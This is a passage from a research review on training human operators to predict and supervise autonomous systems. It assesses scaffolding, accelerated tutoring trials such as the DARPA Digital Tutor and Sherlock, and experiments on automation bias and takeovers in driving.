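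For the task model, which covers how the machine does its assigned jobs, the trainee watches the machine perform some tasks well and others badly. The instructor can slow the action to explain how the parts of a task depend on one another. The training can also record the system's true reliability and show it to her continuously, at important decisions or at the end. The aim is resolution, which is the ability to tell the conditions in which she can trust the machine with a task from those in which she can't.

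The teamwork model covers how the human and the machine share work and communicate. The trainee works with the machine in increasingly difficult scenarios, while the instructor suggests better ways to coordinate, gives immediate feedback and points out any of the machine's requests for help that the trainee missed.

Finally, the analytic model covers how the machine turns information into decisions. Each scenario shows particular strengths or weaknesses, so that the trainee sees where the machine's reasoning works well, where it barely works and where it fails. Trainees are supported with hints, feedback, explanations and questions. Lyons and colleagues consider this the most complete kind of understanding, but they advise teaching it mainly in training, because so much detail could overload an operator during a demanding task.

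It is probably also the hardest model to teach for a new system. Instruments inside the machine can record how it reached a decision, but the Department of Defense warns that they may not be enough to make AI components understandable. An instructor may be able to show a trainee when the wingman's reasoning fails but not explain why.

### How scaffolding works

Instructional scaffolding is support for learners in exercises that would otherwise be too hard for them. As they improve, the exercises get harder and the support shrinks. Suppose an autonomous wingman sometimes confuses two targets when their paths cross. Training might go like this:

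1. The instructor plays the crossing at a quarter of normal speed and points to the labels on the display as they swap.
2. The trainee watches other crossings at normal speed. The instructor waits until each one is over before pointing out what she missed.
3. Before each crossing, the trainee predicts whether the wingman will confuse the targets and explains why she thinks so.
4. Once her predictions are good, the instructor stops helping and adds complications, such as cloud or a weak radio link.

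Slowing the action gives the trainee time to notice something that normally lasts a second. Her explanations matter because she can predict correctly for the wrong reason. She might believe that the wingman struggles with fast targets when the real problem is the angle at which targets cross, and both beliefs would lead to the same predictions until a slow pair crossed at a bad angle. The help has to stop eventually because she won't have it in service, and only her unaided predictions show what she has learned.

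Lyons and colleagues list these kinds of support but give no timetable or pass mark for withdrawing them. Trainees may practise their mistakes if support ends too early, or learn to wait for prompts instead of watching the display if it goes on too long.

Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose a more definite sequence for operators of a Norwegian swarm of surveillance drones. They grade situations by complexity (how many things matter and how they are connected) and by how quickly they change. Operators first learn what the swarm can do at each level. In their example, it can do three tasks alone in a simple, stable situation, but in a complex, fast-moving one it can do only one alone and needs extensive help with a second. Next, operators see how the swarm's abilities change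 as the situation changes. In the last phase, they plan and carry out simulated missions, choose how closely to work with the swarm, and get feedback on that choice. They also practise handing work back to the swarm when a situation becomes simple again. The researchers have proposed experiments on this training but report no results.

### Making rare failures common

A trainee can't learn from failures that never come up, so instructors have to choose scenarios in which they do. Suppose a system fails in 20% of runs in heavy rain and never fails otherwise, and that heavy rain makes up 5% of operations. Its true failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. One trainee watches 50 ordinary runs. Another watches 50 runs of which the instructor has set half in heavy rain. On average, they see the following:

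| | 50 ordinary runs | 50 runs, half in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in heavy rain | 2.5 | 25 |
| Failures | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of seeing no failure | 60% | 0.4% |
| Failure rate in heavy rain | 20% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | 1% | 10% |

The trainee who watches ordinary runs will probably see the system cope with heavy rain two or three times and may conclude that rain is not a problem. The other trainee has a much better chance of learning that it is, so her training is good for resolution. But she also sees the system fail in 10% of her runs, ten times the true rate, which is bad for calibration.

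The instructor can correct the false impression by telling her that heavy rain occurs in one ordinary run in 20, not one in two. Each rainy run in her training therefore stands for 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 ordinary runs, and each dry run for 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. Her five failures count as half a failure in 50 runs, a rate of 1%. The reliability record that Lyons and colleagues suggest could make this correction automatically by showing the failure rate for each condition and an overall rate for the expected mix. If nobody knows how common heavy rain will be, the record can show a range. For example, if heavy rain occurs in 2% to 20% of operations, the overall failure rate is between 0.4% and 4%.

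The trainee should also get the 20% failure rate from the full test record, because 25 rainy runs are too few for her to estimate it reliably. More than nine trainees in ten would see between two and eight failures, so their estimates would range from 8% to 32%.

Correct figures may not be enough to change what trainees do. Breast cancer screening has a similar problem, since fewer than one in 100 women screened have cancer. According to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, training often relies on image sets with many more cancers, and one radiologist said academic training doesn't normally cover how to read normal images. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, radiographers who had trained for six months took a test in which cancers were much more common than in screening. They typically found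 73.3% of the cancers but raised false alarms on 49.5% of the healthy cases. The test deliberately used difficult healthy cases, so the high share of cancers is not the only possible cause of the false alarms.

Operators might also make the opposite error, spotting failures well in training but missing them in service because they are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped extra cancer cases into a radiology practice's normal workload, bringing cancers to about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Supervising a machine is different from reading X-rays, and experiments that expose operators to automation failures are more direct evidence. Still, it would be sensible to end the training with a long series of runs that have the natural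 mix of scenarios, and to assess trainees on those.

### Later tests of parts of the method

Lyons and colleagues support their method with earlier research on education, teams and automation, but they did not test it. Other researchers have since tried training and review methods that resemble parts of it.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested something close to asking trainees to explain. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed for soldiers, to assessing AI. Their participants knew the subject and looked for faults in an AI agent that played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. All of them could see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review. In the review, a facilitator goes over what should have happened at each decision, and the participant then describes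 what did happen, why, and what they learned. Participants who followed the review were, on average, almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular fault, and more of the faults they reported were real.

This is good evidence that working through an explanation is more useful than just seeing it. But the review combines several steps, so the result doesn't show how much the participants' own explanations contributed. Participants also had the review to guide them while they looked for faults, whereas scaffolding is meant to build a skill that lasts after the support is removed.

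Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested more directly how support can be adjusted to the learner. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, they taught people online to predict the routes of simulated robots on small grids. One robot delivers a package and treats crossing a patch of mud as being as bad as making three moves. If it makes a two-move detour around the mud, the learner can infer that mud is at least as bad as two moves. If it then goes through the mud to avoid a four-move detour, she knows that mud is no worse than four.

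Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, in a planned order. The second also took tests and saw the right answer after a mistake. The third got all of this plus a further demonstration after each mistake and more tests until they answered correctly. All participants then predicted the robots' routes in new situations. Lee and colleagues measured each prediction's "regret", which is how much worse the route was than the best one by the robot's own scoring. Average regret was 0.42 in the first group and 0.24 in the third, a reduction of 43%. The second group averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either. Most of the benefit came in the harder of two tasks. Extra practice is unlikely to explain the benefit, because the typical total number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group.

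Participants in the three groups rated their own understanding similarly, even though their predictions differed. This is a problem for any plan to validate a system through operators' perceptions, because an operator who feels she understands the system may predict it no better than one who doesn't.

A fixed sequence of lessons can also move on too quickly. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee and the same two colleagues had tried carefully ordered demonstrations without tests along the way. They report that people understood the ideas taught late in the sequence better, but the early ones worse.

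In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used similar grid tasks to test two more kinds of support. Some participants had to explain their predictions, and others had to correct a wrong route and explain the error. Neither group did significantly better than a control group, either immediately or a day or so later. Both improved slightly between the two tests while the control group got worse, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Only 39 people took part and 30 returned for the later test, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations. The review that Khanna and colleagues tested was more structured, which may be one reason it worked better.

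All three grid studies are very different from testing an autonomous aircraft. The robots always acted optimally by their own scoring, so participants learned the robots' objectives, which are part of the intentional model, but never had to predict when a robot would fail.

### Who knows enough to teach?

An instructor can point out a missed cue only if she knows it matters. When a system is new, nobody may know which cues matter, and this is the most serious practical objection to the method.

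Software can find some of the failures. The Department of Defense describes automated searches that run a simulated system under many conditions to find where its behaviour changes sharply. Suppose a wingman tracks two targets correctly when they cross at 90 degrees but confuses them at very small angles. The program tries 45 degrees, then halves the remaining range with each run. If there is a single threshold and the results are repeatable, ten runs narrow it down to less than a tenth of a degree. Real searches vary many conditions at once and need statistical methods, but they also concentrate on the boundary between success and failure. Instructors could then build exercises from pairs of runs, one on each side of that boundary.

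These searches need a realistic simulation, and an operator can't always see the conditions they find. If the wingman's failures depend on a crossing angle that the pilot's display doesn't show, she can't use the result. Someone who knows the job then has to find a visible warning sign or ask the designers to add one.

Safety analysts can also find dangerous situations before a failure happens. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they map how people and machines control one another and ask how each control action could cause harm, for example by coming too late or lasting too long. The Department of Defense cites a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the flight-test procedures changed in 49 places. Some handovers between human and machine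 were ambiguous, and these would make a good exercise for the teamwork model.

The programmers and analysts will still miss some failures, and training on known failures could make operators worse at noticing others. The trainee who watches 25 runs in heavy rain sees only 25 in other conditions, instead of the usual 47 or 48, and may believe that rain is the only thing to worry about. A programme could therefore include runs for which the instructor has no prepared lesson. The after-action review suits these runs well, because Khanna and colleagues designed it for situations with no objectively right answer.

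### When the trainees are also the judges

Lyons and colleagues want the same training to "foster" trust and to help people assess trustworthiness accurately. These aims conflict if the system is poor, because an operator encouraged to trust it may evaluate it too leniently.

An experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite shows how easily trust can change without good reason. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), a robot guided people through a virtual building and then offered to lead them out in an emergency. People who had seen it make mistakes on the way in tended not to follow it. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely, even though it was no better at finding the exit than before.

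Scaffolding also uses explanations. When a wingman abandons the aircraft it should protect, the instructor may explain that two of its goals conflicted. The explanation helps the trainee predict when this will happen again, but it can also make a defect sound like a reasonable choice, so she doesn't report it.

In the method's defence, its scenarios deliberately show the machine performing badly to teach trainees when not to rely on it. A trainee who has just seen five failures in 50 runs could well trust the system too little. The training could therefore leave operators with too much or too little trust, and testers can measure which. Before each unaided run, the trainee states how likely the system is to succeed, and testers compare her forecasts with the results using the Brier score. If the training has only made her more confident, her score will worsen whenever the system fails.

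At the Department of Defense, testers establish how trustworthy a system is, while military leaders separately use education and training to manage differences in how much individuals trust it. This separation protects the evidence from bias, but it doesn't give test players the expertise they need during the test. A programme could instead train some crews with scaffolding and others in the ordinary way, then have people who designed neither the system nor the lessons compare the two groups' forecasts on the same new runs. This comparison would also test the scaffolding method, which has lacked a trial since 2017.

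## Trials of accelerated training in other technical jobs

The American armed forces have run trials of accelerated training in older technical jobs. These trials test the scaffolding proposal's assumption that a short course can produce judgement that normally takes years to develop. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives good reason to doubt this assumption. It cites considerable evidence that expertise takes up to ten years to develop. If that time could not be shortened, no test programme could train expert operators in time.

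### The Digital Tutor

In 2005, DARPA and the US Navy began developing a computer tutor for recruits who would maintain the Navy's computer networks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) explains that the tutor was meant to give beginners several years' worth of skill in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for initial training in the job.

The developers interviewed technicians whose colleagues considered them experts, looking for the problems and experiences that had taught them most. They then auditioned teachers in half-hour tutoring sessions and picked 24 who knew a subject deeply and taught well one to one. The developers recorded these tutors teaching almost all of a 16-week course and used the recordings as the model for the software. Recruiting the tutors and running the course took about half of the project's funding.

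A student learns a concept and then uses it to repair a fault in a working network that runs the Navy's own software. The program tracks the student's steps and uses them to diagnose misunderstandings and select the next problem. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) lists its teaching rules. It never gives the right answer or a direct hint, and it often questions right answers. If a student misapplies a concept she has already mastered, it lets her continue until the mistake becomes obvious. It calls a human instructor when it can't handle the conversation. Each topic lasts about a week, and quick students get harder problems instead of finishing early.

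In March and April 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared three groups of 12 sailors: graduates of the tutor, graduates of a 35-week classroom course, and technicians with just over nine years of experience in the fleet, whose commands had picked them as especially capable. In the main test, teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults. The faults came from about 20,000 reports of problems that fleet technicians had failed to solve and passed to specialists on shore.

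| | Tutor (16 weeks) | Classroom (35 weeks) | Fleet (about nine years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 | 33 | 52 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 74% | 38% | 52% |
| Share of attempts that left new harm in the network | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Score on a separate security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The tutor's graduates solved twice as many problems as the fleet technicians and were about a third as likely to leave the network with a new fault. On a written test, they averaged 238, compared with 133 for the classroom group and 105 for the fleet technicians, according to *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017). Fletcher and Morrison give higher scores for all three groups, but the gaps are similar. The written test probably favors recent students, since technicians who have spent years on one kind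 of equipment forget the rest of the syllabus.

### How large was the effect?

Researchers often express a result like this as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. For the repair exercise, Fletcher and Morrison compared the total scores of the teams. The tutor's four teams averaged 132.38 points and the fleet's four averaged 70.00, with a combined standard deviation of 12.94:

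(132.38 − 70.00) ÷ 12.94 = 4.82

A correction for small samples reduces this to 4.19, which is enormous. But in an earlier report on the same exercise, Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, compared scores on single problems, each marked from 0 to 5:

(3.78 − 2.00) ÷ 2.09 = 0.85

Both calculations are correct. Scores on single problems vary a lot because a team often either solves a problem or gets almost nothing for it. Each team's total covers about 35 problems, so good and bad results partly cancel out, and the totals vary much less relative to the gap between the groups. Neither figure measures how much better one sailor is than another, and 4.19 is not comparable with effect sizes from ordinary courses, which usually describe individuals.

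An earlier trial did test sailors individually. In November 2010, 20 sailors who had spent seven weeks with the unfinished tutor averaged 26.6 points on a set of repair problems, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. The effect size of 1.86 is probably the best single estimate of the tutor's effect on a typical student, though the trial didn't include a comparison with fleet technicians.

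The tutor's graduates had no clear advantage in network design or security. When two six-person teams from each group designed and built a network, the tutor's graduates led the fleet technicians by a small margin that could easily be chance. On security, they did worse than the fleet technicians and no better than the classroom group. His command had recalled the project's security expert soon after the human-tutored course began, and the developers replaced him with technicians who were less expert in both security and tutoring. Students learned much of the security material from lectures. The sailors taught by human tutors in 2009 also trailed the fleet on security, so the weakness predated the software version of the course.

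### Who took the tests and who ran them

Twelve sailors make only four teams of three, so one unusually good team could shift the result considerably. Even so, the gap in the repair exercise was far too large to put down to chance. A more serious problem is that the tutor's 12 graduates may not have been typical. Fletcher and Casebeer write that they were chosen at random from two classes of 20. But Morrison and Fletcher found that they scored 1.73 standard deviations higher on the written test than 26 of their classmates, a gap that random selection would produce less than once in 10,000 times. The classroom group scored about the same as its own classmates.

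Even the tutor's students who weren't picked for the repair exercise beat the fleet technicians by two standard deviations on the written test, so the advantage in knowledge doesn't depend on who was picked. But the 12 who were picked might have solved more problems in the exercise than typical graduates would have.

The Institute for Defense Analyses did not build the tutor, but DARPA paid for both the tutor and the 2012 report. The contractor's staff ran the test networks, and the developer supplied some of the questions for the written test, which the institute and the Navy vetted. Senior Navy technicians and engineers marked the practical exercises.

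In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers asked whether the developers had simply taught to the test. To some extent they had, but the test used real faults that crews had failed to resolve, so preparing for it also prepared students for the job. A later project gives some evidence that the skills were useful elsewhere. According to Fletcher, 100 military veterans began an 18-week civilian version and 97 finished. The 86 who looked for work started on an average of $73,000 a year, typical pay for a technician with three to five years of experience. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have found similar jobs without the course.

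The result would be hard for others to repeat. Matuschak complains in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a set of notes on the project, that the published descriptions contain too little detail to build on.

### Sherlock and the unfamiliar machine

Sherlock, an older tutor, taught Air Force technicians to find faults in the electronics of the F-15 fighter. They do this with a test station, a large machine that sends signals to a suspect part and measures what comes back. The hardest faults to find are in the station itself, because almost nothing it does is visible. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) estimates that expertise of this kind normally takes eight to ten years to develop.

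Sherlock simulates the station and gives trainees a series of increasingly difficult faults. They can ask for coaching, which fades as they progress, and after each fault they compare their solution with an expert's. This resembles the scaffolding that Lyons and colleagues propose.

Gott's experiment, at three air bases, involved 41 technicians with an average of 33 months in the job. After a first test, 18 of them used Sherlock for one and a half to two hours a day over about seven days, while 23 carried on learning from senior colleagues in the workshop. Assignment to the two groups was random. Another 13 technicians, with an average of more than ten years in the job, took the tests for comparison. In the main test, a technician talked through each step he would take to find a fault. Gott also tested everyone on a piece of equipment that none of them had seen before. The average scores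 were:

| | Ordinary training | Sherlock | Ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar equipment | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |

After less than three weeks of part-time practice with Sherlock, junior technicians outscored the veterans on familiar equipment. Their scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 37 in the group that had ordinary training, so Sherlock seems to have helped the weakest technicians most. Technicians who trained with Sherlock were much less likely to replace parts just because they had run out of ideas, but they took unsafe actions about as often as the others.

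The second row is more relevant to a new autonomous system. On unfamiliar equipment, Sherlock closed three quarters of the gap between the junior technicians and the veterans, so long experience apparently teaches something that helps with a new machine and that Sherlock taught only in part. However, the unfamiliar equipment was still electronic test equipment, and the same methods of tracing a signal applied to it. An autonomous aircraft that has learned its behaviour from data may have little in common with the last machine its operator used.

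The Air Force laboratory that evaluated Sherlock had also developed it, with the University of Pittsburgh, and in the main test technicians described what they would do instead of doing it. But the experiment had a proper control group, and other trials had similar results. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes an earlier field test at two F-15 bases, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours on the tutor. According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. In a trial of the prototype, the advantage lasted at least six months.

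### Hard cases, feedback and retention

ShadowBox is a cheaper method that needs no simulator or tutoring software. Klein and Borders evaluated it in 2016. Trainees work through a written scenario that stops at several decisions. At each one, they rank the options and give their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked them and why. The experts have to go through the scenario only once, however many people train on it. Researchers typically score trainees on how closely they match the panel, which is a good measure only if the panel is right.

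Hoffman and Feltovich conclude from a large body of training research and two meetings of specialists that intermediate and advanced learners benefit significantly from challenging cases, even though their performance may suffer at first. Learners remember skills for longer if they spread practice out over time and don't repeat the same task twice in a row. A programme that does all its training in the week before a test may therefore get good results in that test but poor ones a few months later.

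Hoffman and Feltovich conclude that learners need to know both whether they were right (outcome feedback) and whether they went about it the right way (process feedback), but that instructors sometimes have to withhold feedback, and that the right balance changes as learners improve. They also warn that people who first meet a complex subject in simplified form can hold on to serious misunderstandings. This is a problem for scaffolding, which starts with easy versions. An instructor who begins with two targets crossing slowly in a clear sky should probably tell trainees early what the exercise leaves out.

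Recent evidence suggests that the Digital Tutor's results are exceptional. *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training* (Johnson, 2025) combined 12 studies of training systems that adjust to the learner, in fields such as aviation, medicine and defence. The average effect size was 0.56, with 0.72 for novices, 0.45 for intermediate learners and 0.32 for advanced ones. Few of the studies followed learners beyond the first sessions. It isn't obvious which figure would apply to a veteran pilot with a new autonomous wingman, since she is an advanced pilot who has never worked with the machine.

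The successful programmes work in much the same way. Their developers collect difficult cases, put many of them into a short period, and give trainees quick feedback based on what experts know. A network technician who meets one very difficult fault every two weeks would take nine and a half years to meet about 250, while a student who works on five a day would get through the same number in ten weeks. Training can leave out the routine work and waiting that take up most of the technician's time, but it can't shorten the time a person needs to think about each case, or to forget and relearn it.

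### Training without existing experts

All of these programmes relied on people who had already mastered the job, whereas a new autonomous system has no such experts. The Digital Tutor's developers copied 24 expert tutors, and Sherlock's developers studied hundreds of airmen at different levels of skill. Hoffman and Feltovich found that in every demonstration of faster progress to high proficiency in complex military jobs, somebody had captured the reasoning of the most experienced experts and turned it into practice problems.

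When the Digital Tutor lost its expert, its advantage over classroom teaching in security disappeared, which suggests that having a good expert could matter a lot. But the students lost most of their one-to-one tutoring on security at the same time, which may also explain the result. They still matched a classroom group that had trained for more than twice as long, so accelerated training without a good expert may be mediocre rather than useless.

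Experts do several jobs in these programmes, and some are easier to replace than others. An operator learning to predict an autonomous system can get outcome feedback without an expert. She predicts whether the wingman will lose its target, then watches the run to see whether she was right. She still needs an expert for process feedback, because someone has to tell her which sign she should have noticed.

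A new system's designers and testers can provide some of the expertise its operators need. Gott divides a fault-finder's skill into knowledge of how the equipment works, knowledge of how to carry out procedures, and strategy, which is deciding what to do and when. Designers know how the system is supposed to work, and testers who have run early versions know something about handling it. Experienced pilots can contribute strategy from their own job, although some of it may not suit the new machine. No one person has all three. Gott also notes that training in theory without practice in applying it has repeatedly failed, so a briefing from the designers is not enough.

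Logs of early failures could replace the Navy's trouble reports as a source of difficult cases, but they would contain far fewer. The fleet sends about 5,000 unsolved problems ashore every year. The system in the earlier example fails in 1% of runs, with failures split equally among ten kinds. A log of 1,000 runs would hold about ten failures and would probably lack three or four of the ten kinds, because each has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never occurring. Simulated runs can add cases if the simulation is realistic enough. A log also records what the machine did, which isn't necessarily what the operator could see at the time.

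Mueller and Klein (2011) suggested an "experiential user guide" that records what surprised a system's early users, so that later users can learn from it. Unlike a manual, which explains how a system should work, the guide shows where users' mental models were wrong. An entry for an autonomous wingman might describe how it turned back halfway to a target, what the pilot thought was happening, what the engineers later found, and which item on the display would have shown the reason. Each entry takes an hour to write and requires only one person to have had the experience.

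Such a guide omits failures that nobody noticed and those that a cautious pilot prevented by taking over early. Users may also misunderstand what caused a surprise, so an engineer should check each entry against the recorded data. Each entry also needs to include the software version, because an update can fix the problem described or create a different one.

Most test programmes don't have time to build a full tutor. The Digital Tutor took about seven years from project start to final assessment, and Sherlock came out of a research programme that lasted more than ten. Both taught jobs that changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful. A system updated weekly would change hundreds of times while developers built a tutor for it.

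A test team could use the same elements in a simpler way. After each flight, it could write up anything that surprised the crew and have an engineer check the explanation. The next crew would work through the case as an exercise, predicting the outcome and giving their reasons before seeing what happened. The first crews would still learn slowly, but they would become the experts whom later crews learn from.

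## Experiments on training people to supervise automation

The Digital Tutor and Sherlock taught people to repair equipment. Supervising an autonomous system is different because the system is usually right and the operator has to notice the few times it isn't. To find out how well training prepares people for this, researchers train groups in different ways and then make a simulated system fail. In these experiments, people who have already seen one kind of failure are better at catching it again, but not much better at catching other kinds. Training also changes what people know about a system more reliably than it changes what they do when the system fails.

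### Meeting failures during training

Several of the experiments use a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappears after ten seconds. She also has two side tasks, including writing down a reading once a minute, so checking the aid takes time away from those tasks.

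*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used this simulation to compare a warning about failure with real experience of it. The experimenters recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in one session and practised with the aid on ten faults on another day. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout practice. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure the students knew it had missed them.

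In the test, everyone worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18% of those who had met missed alarms during practice. The groups were small (the percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but chance would produce such a wide gap less than once in 100 times. The students who had practised with missed alarms also checked more readings while no alarm was showing, opening 19 a minute compared with 14 in the warned group.

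When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of the warned students overlooked it, about the same as the 18% in the other group. They had learned about as much from a single missed alarm as the others had from the training, so the training made a difference only at the first failure. That difference matters a great deal for an aircraft whose first failure could destroy it, but very little for a warehouse robot that will fail again next week.

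For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Most students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. When checking diagnoses, both groups had looked at about 60% of the relevant readings on average. The students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% from the start, while those who followed it had looked at 49%.

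### Whether the lesson carries over to other failures

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in the same laboratory in which the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice but never missed a fault. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when no alarm was showing.

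In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that always worked, one that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or one that sometimes missed faults. A week later, they all took a three-hour test in which the aid missed a fault and gave a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to far more errors than missed faults did.

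Bahner and colleagues point out that this is partly a good sign, because people can distinguish between a machine's functions. An aid that misses alarms may still diagnose faults well, and an operator who distrusted all its output would lose a lot of good advice. But a pilot who has practised with a wingman that loses its target may be no more likely than before to question its fuel estimate.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. This is practical even for a new system, because its designers can list what it does (track targets, plan routes, manage fuel) long before anyone knows how each function will fail, and an instructor can fake a failure of each one in a simulator. It is less clear whether a faked failure would prepare operators for a different, real failure of the same function, because the missed alarms in the first experiment's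 test were the same kind of event as those in training.

When the failures do match, experience also helps people resist wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulation. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. After another five or 20 correct diagnoses, every student received a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

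Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened all the readings they needed. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five seemed not to have taken them in. Telling such people to check more would be useless, because they were already checking. Making trainees say what a reading means before they accept the machine's advice might help, though this experiment didn't test that.

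The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Reichenbach and colleagues' result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a drop from 20% to 5% would still be well worth having in a test programme.

### Hearing about limits and meeting them

In the life-support experiments, a general warning did little to prepare people for the first missed alarm. More specific information might work better. Most research on this concerns cars.

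In one experiment, researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants to form three matched groups. Each group read a different description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the one in front. One description listed every situation in which the system could fail, another listed none, and the third added failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

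*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on how drivers learn to use automation, reports that experience gradually corrected drivers' wrong and incomplete mental models. Drivers who had read an idealised description trusted the system more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they ran into limits they hadn't been told about. The thesis concludes that trial and error without information is not enough to build stable trust. These findings are a good reason to tell operators about known weaknesses, but drivers with stable trust won't necessarily notice when the system fails.

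Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, studied both drivers' knowledge and their behavior. In the first experiment, 60 people learned what cruise control and lane-keeping systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. One group received only this training, another also answered questions and received feedback, and a third also learned about the driver's responsibilities, such as avoiding distraction. A second experiment divided another 60 people between videos and lessons in a real car, with either a demonstration or hands-on practice. Afterwards, everyone drove a simulator through situations the automation could not handle.

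All the groups knew more after training than before. Feedback produced the largest gains in the first experiment, and lessons in a real car beat videos in the second. But no kind of training significantly improved decisions about when to switch the automation off. Lessons in the car may have helped most in situations similar to those taught, which would fit the life-support results, but Zhang and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

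This doesn't show that training is useless, because every driver had some training, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The experiments could also have missed quite large differences. If each driver made one decision and 50% of a group of 20 got it right, another group of 20 would have to reach nearly 90% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Several decisions per driver make an experiment more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest benefit.

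Earlier studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues generally favour practice over reading. In one, information from owner's manuals didn't help drivers decide when to take over. In another, people who practised with a collision-warning system in a simulator understood it better and drove more safely than people who only read the manual. Similarly, in a comparison of written, video and interactive guides to automated driving, people who used the interactive guide watched the road and displays more than the others when the automation was less reliable. This is close to resolution, since they paid more attention when the system was more likely to fail.

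### Practising the takeover

A driver can know a system's limits and still be slow or clumsy when she has to take over. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of training for 48 people who had held a driving licence for no more than a year. They used a simulated car that drives itself, lets the driver do other things, and alerts her to take control when it reaches its limits. One group of 16 learned only how to operate the system. Another also studied its limits, recent crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. A third group covered all of this and practised taking over.

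Both groups with extra training looked back at the road sooner and reacted faster than the group with basic instructions. Only the group that practised also steered more smoothly, scanned more of the scene and took fewer long glances away from the road. Several of these differences were only just statistically significant, and the researchers measured many outcomes, so one or two may be due to chance, though the evidence for faster reactions is much stronger.

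The car in this experiment always alerted drivers when it needed their help, so they didn't have to notice failures themselves. A safety pilot may get no alert, because a system that has misinterpreted a situation often can't detect its own mistake. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about training people to respond to alerts, but little about training them to notice failures.

What the training emphasizes may also matter. Wang and colleagues cite research by DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in which drivers took over sooner after training that stressed their own responsibility than after training that stressed the system's limits. The training on limits also made people, particularly novices, less interested in using the system. The scaffolding proposal includes many demonstrations of failure, so it may have the same drawback.

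Training can also give people a routine they can follow without knowing what has gone wrong. For example, *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) proposes teaching drivers to check, assess and then take over. A general routine might carry over to unfamiliar failures better than a lesson about one particular failure. Researchers could test this fairly easily by teaching the routine with one set of failures and testing people on a different set.

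### Training with an autonomous teammate

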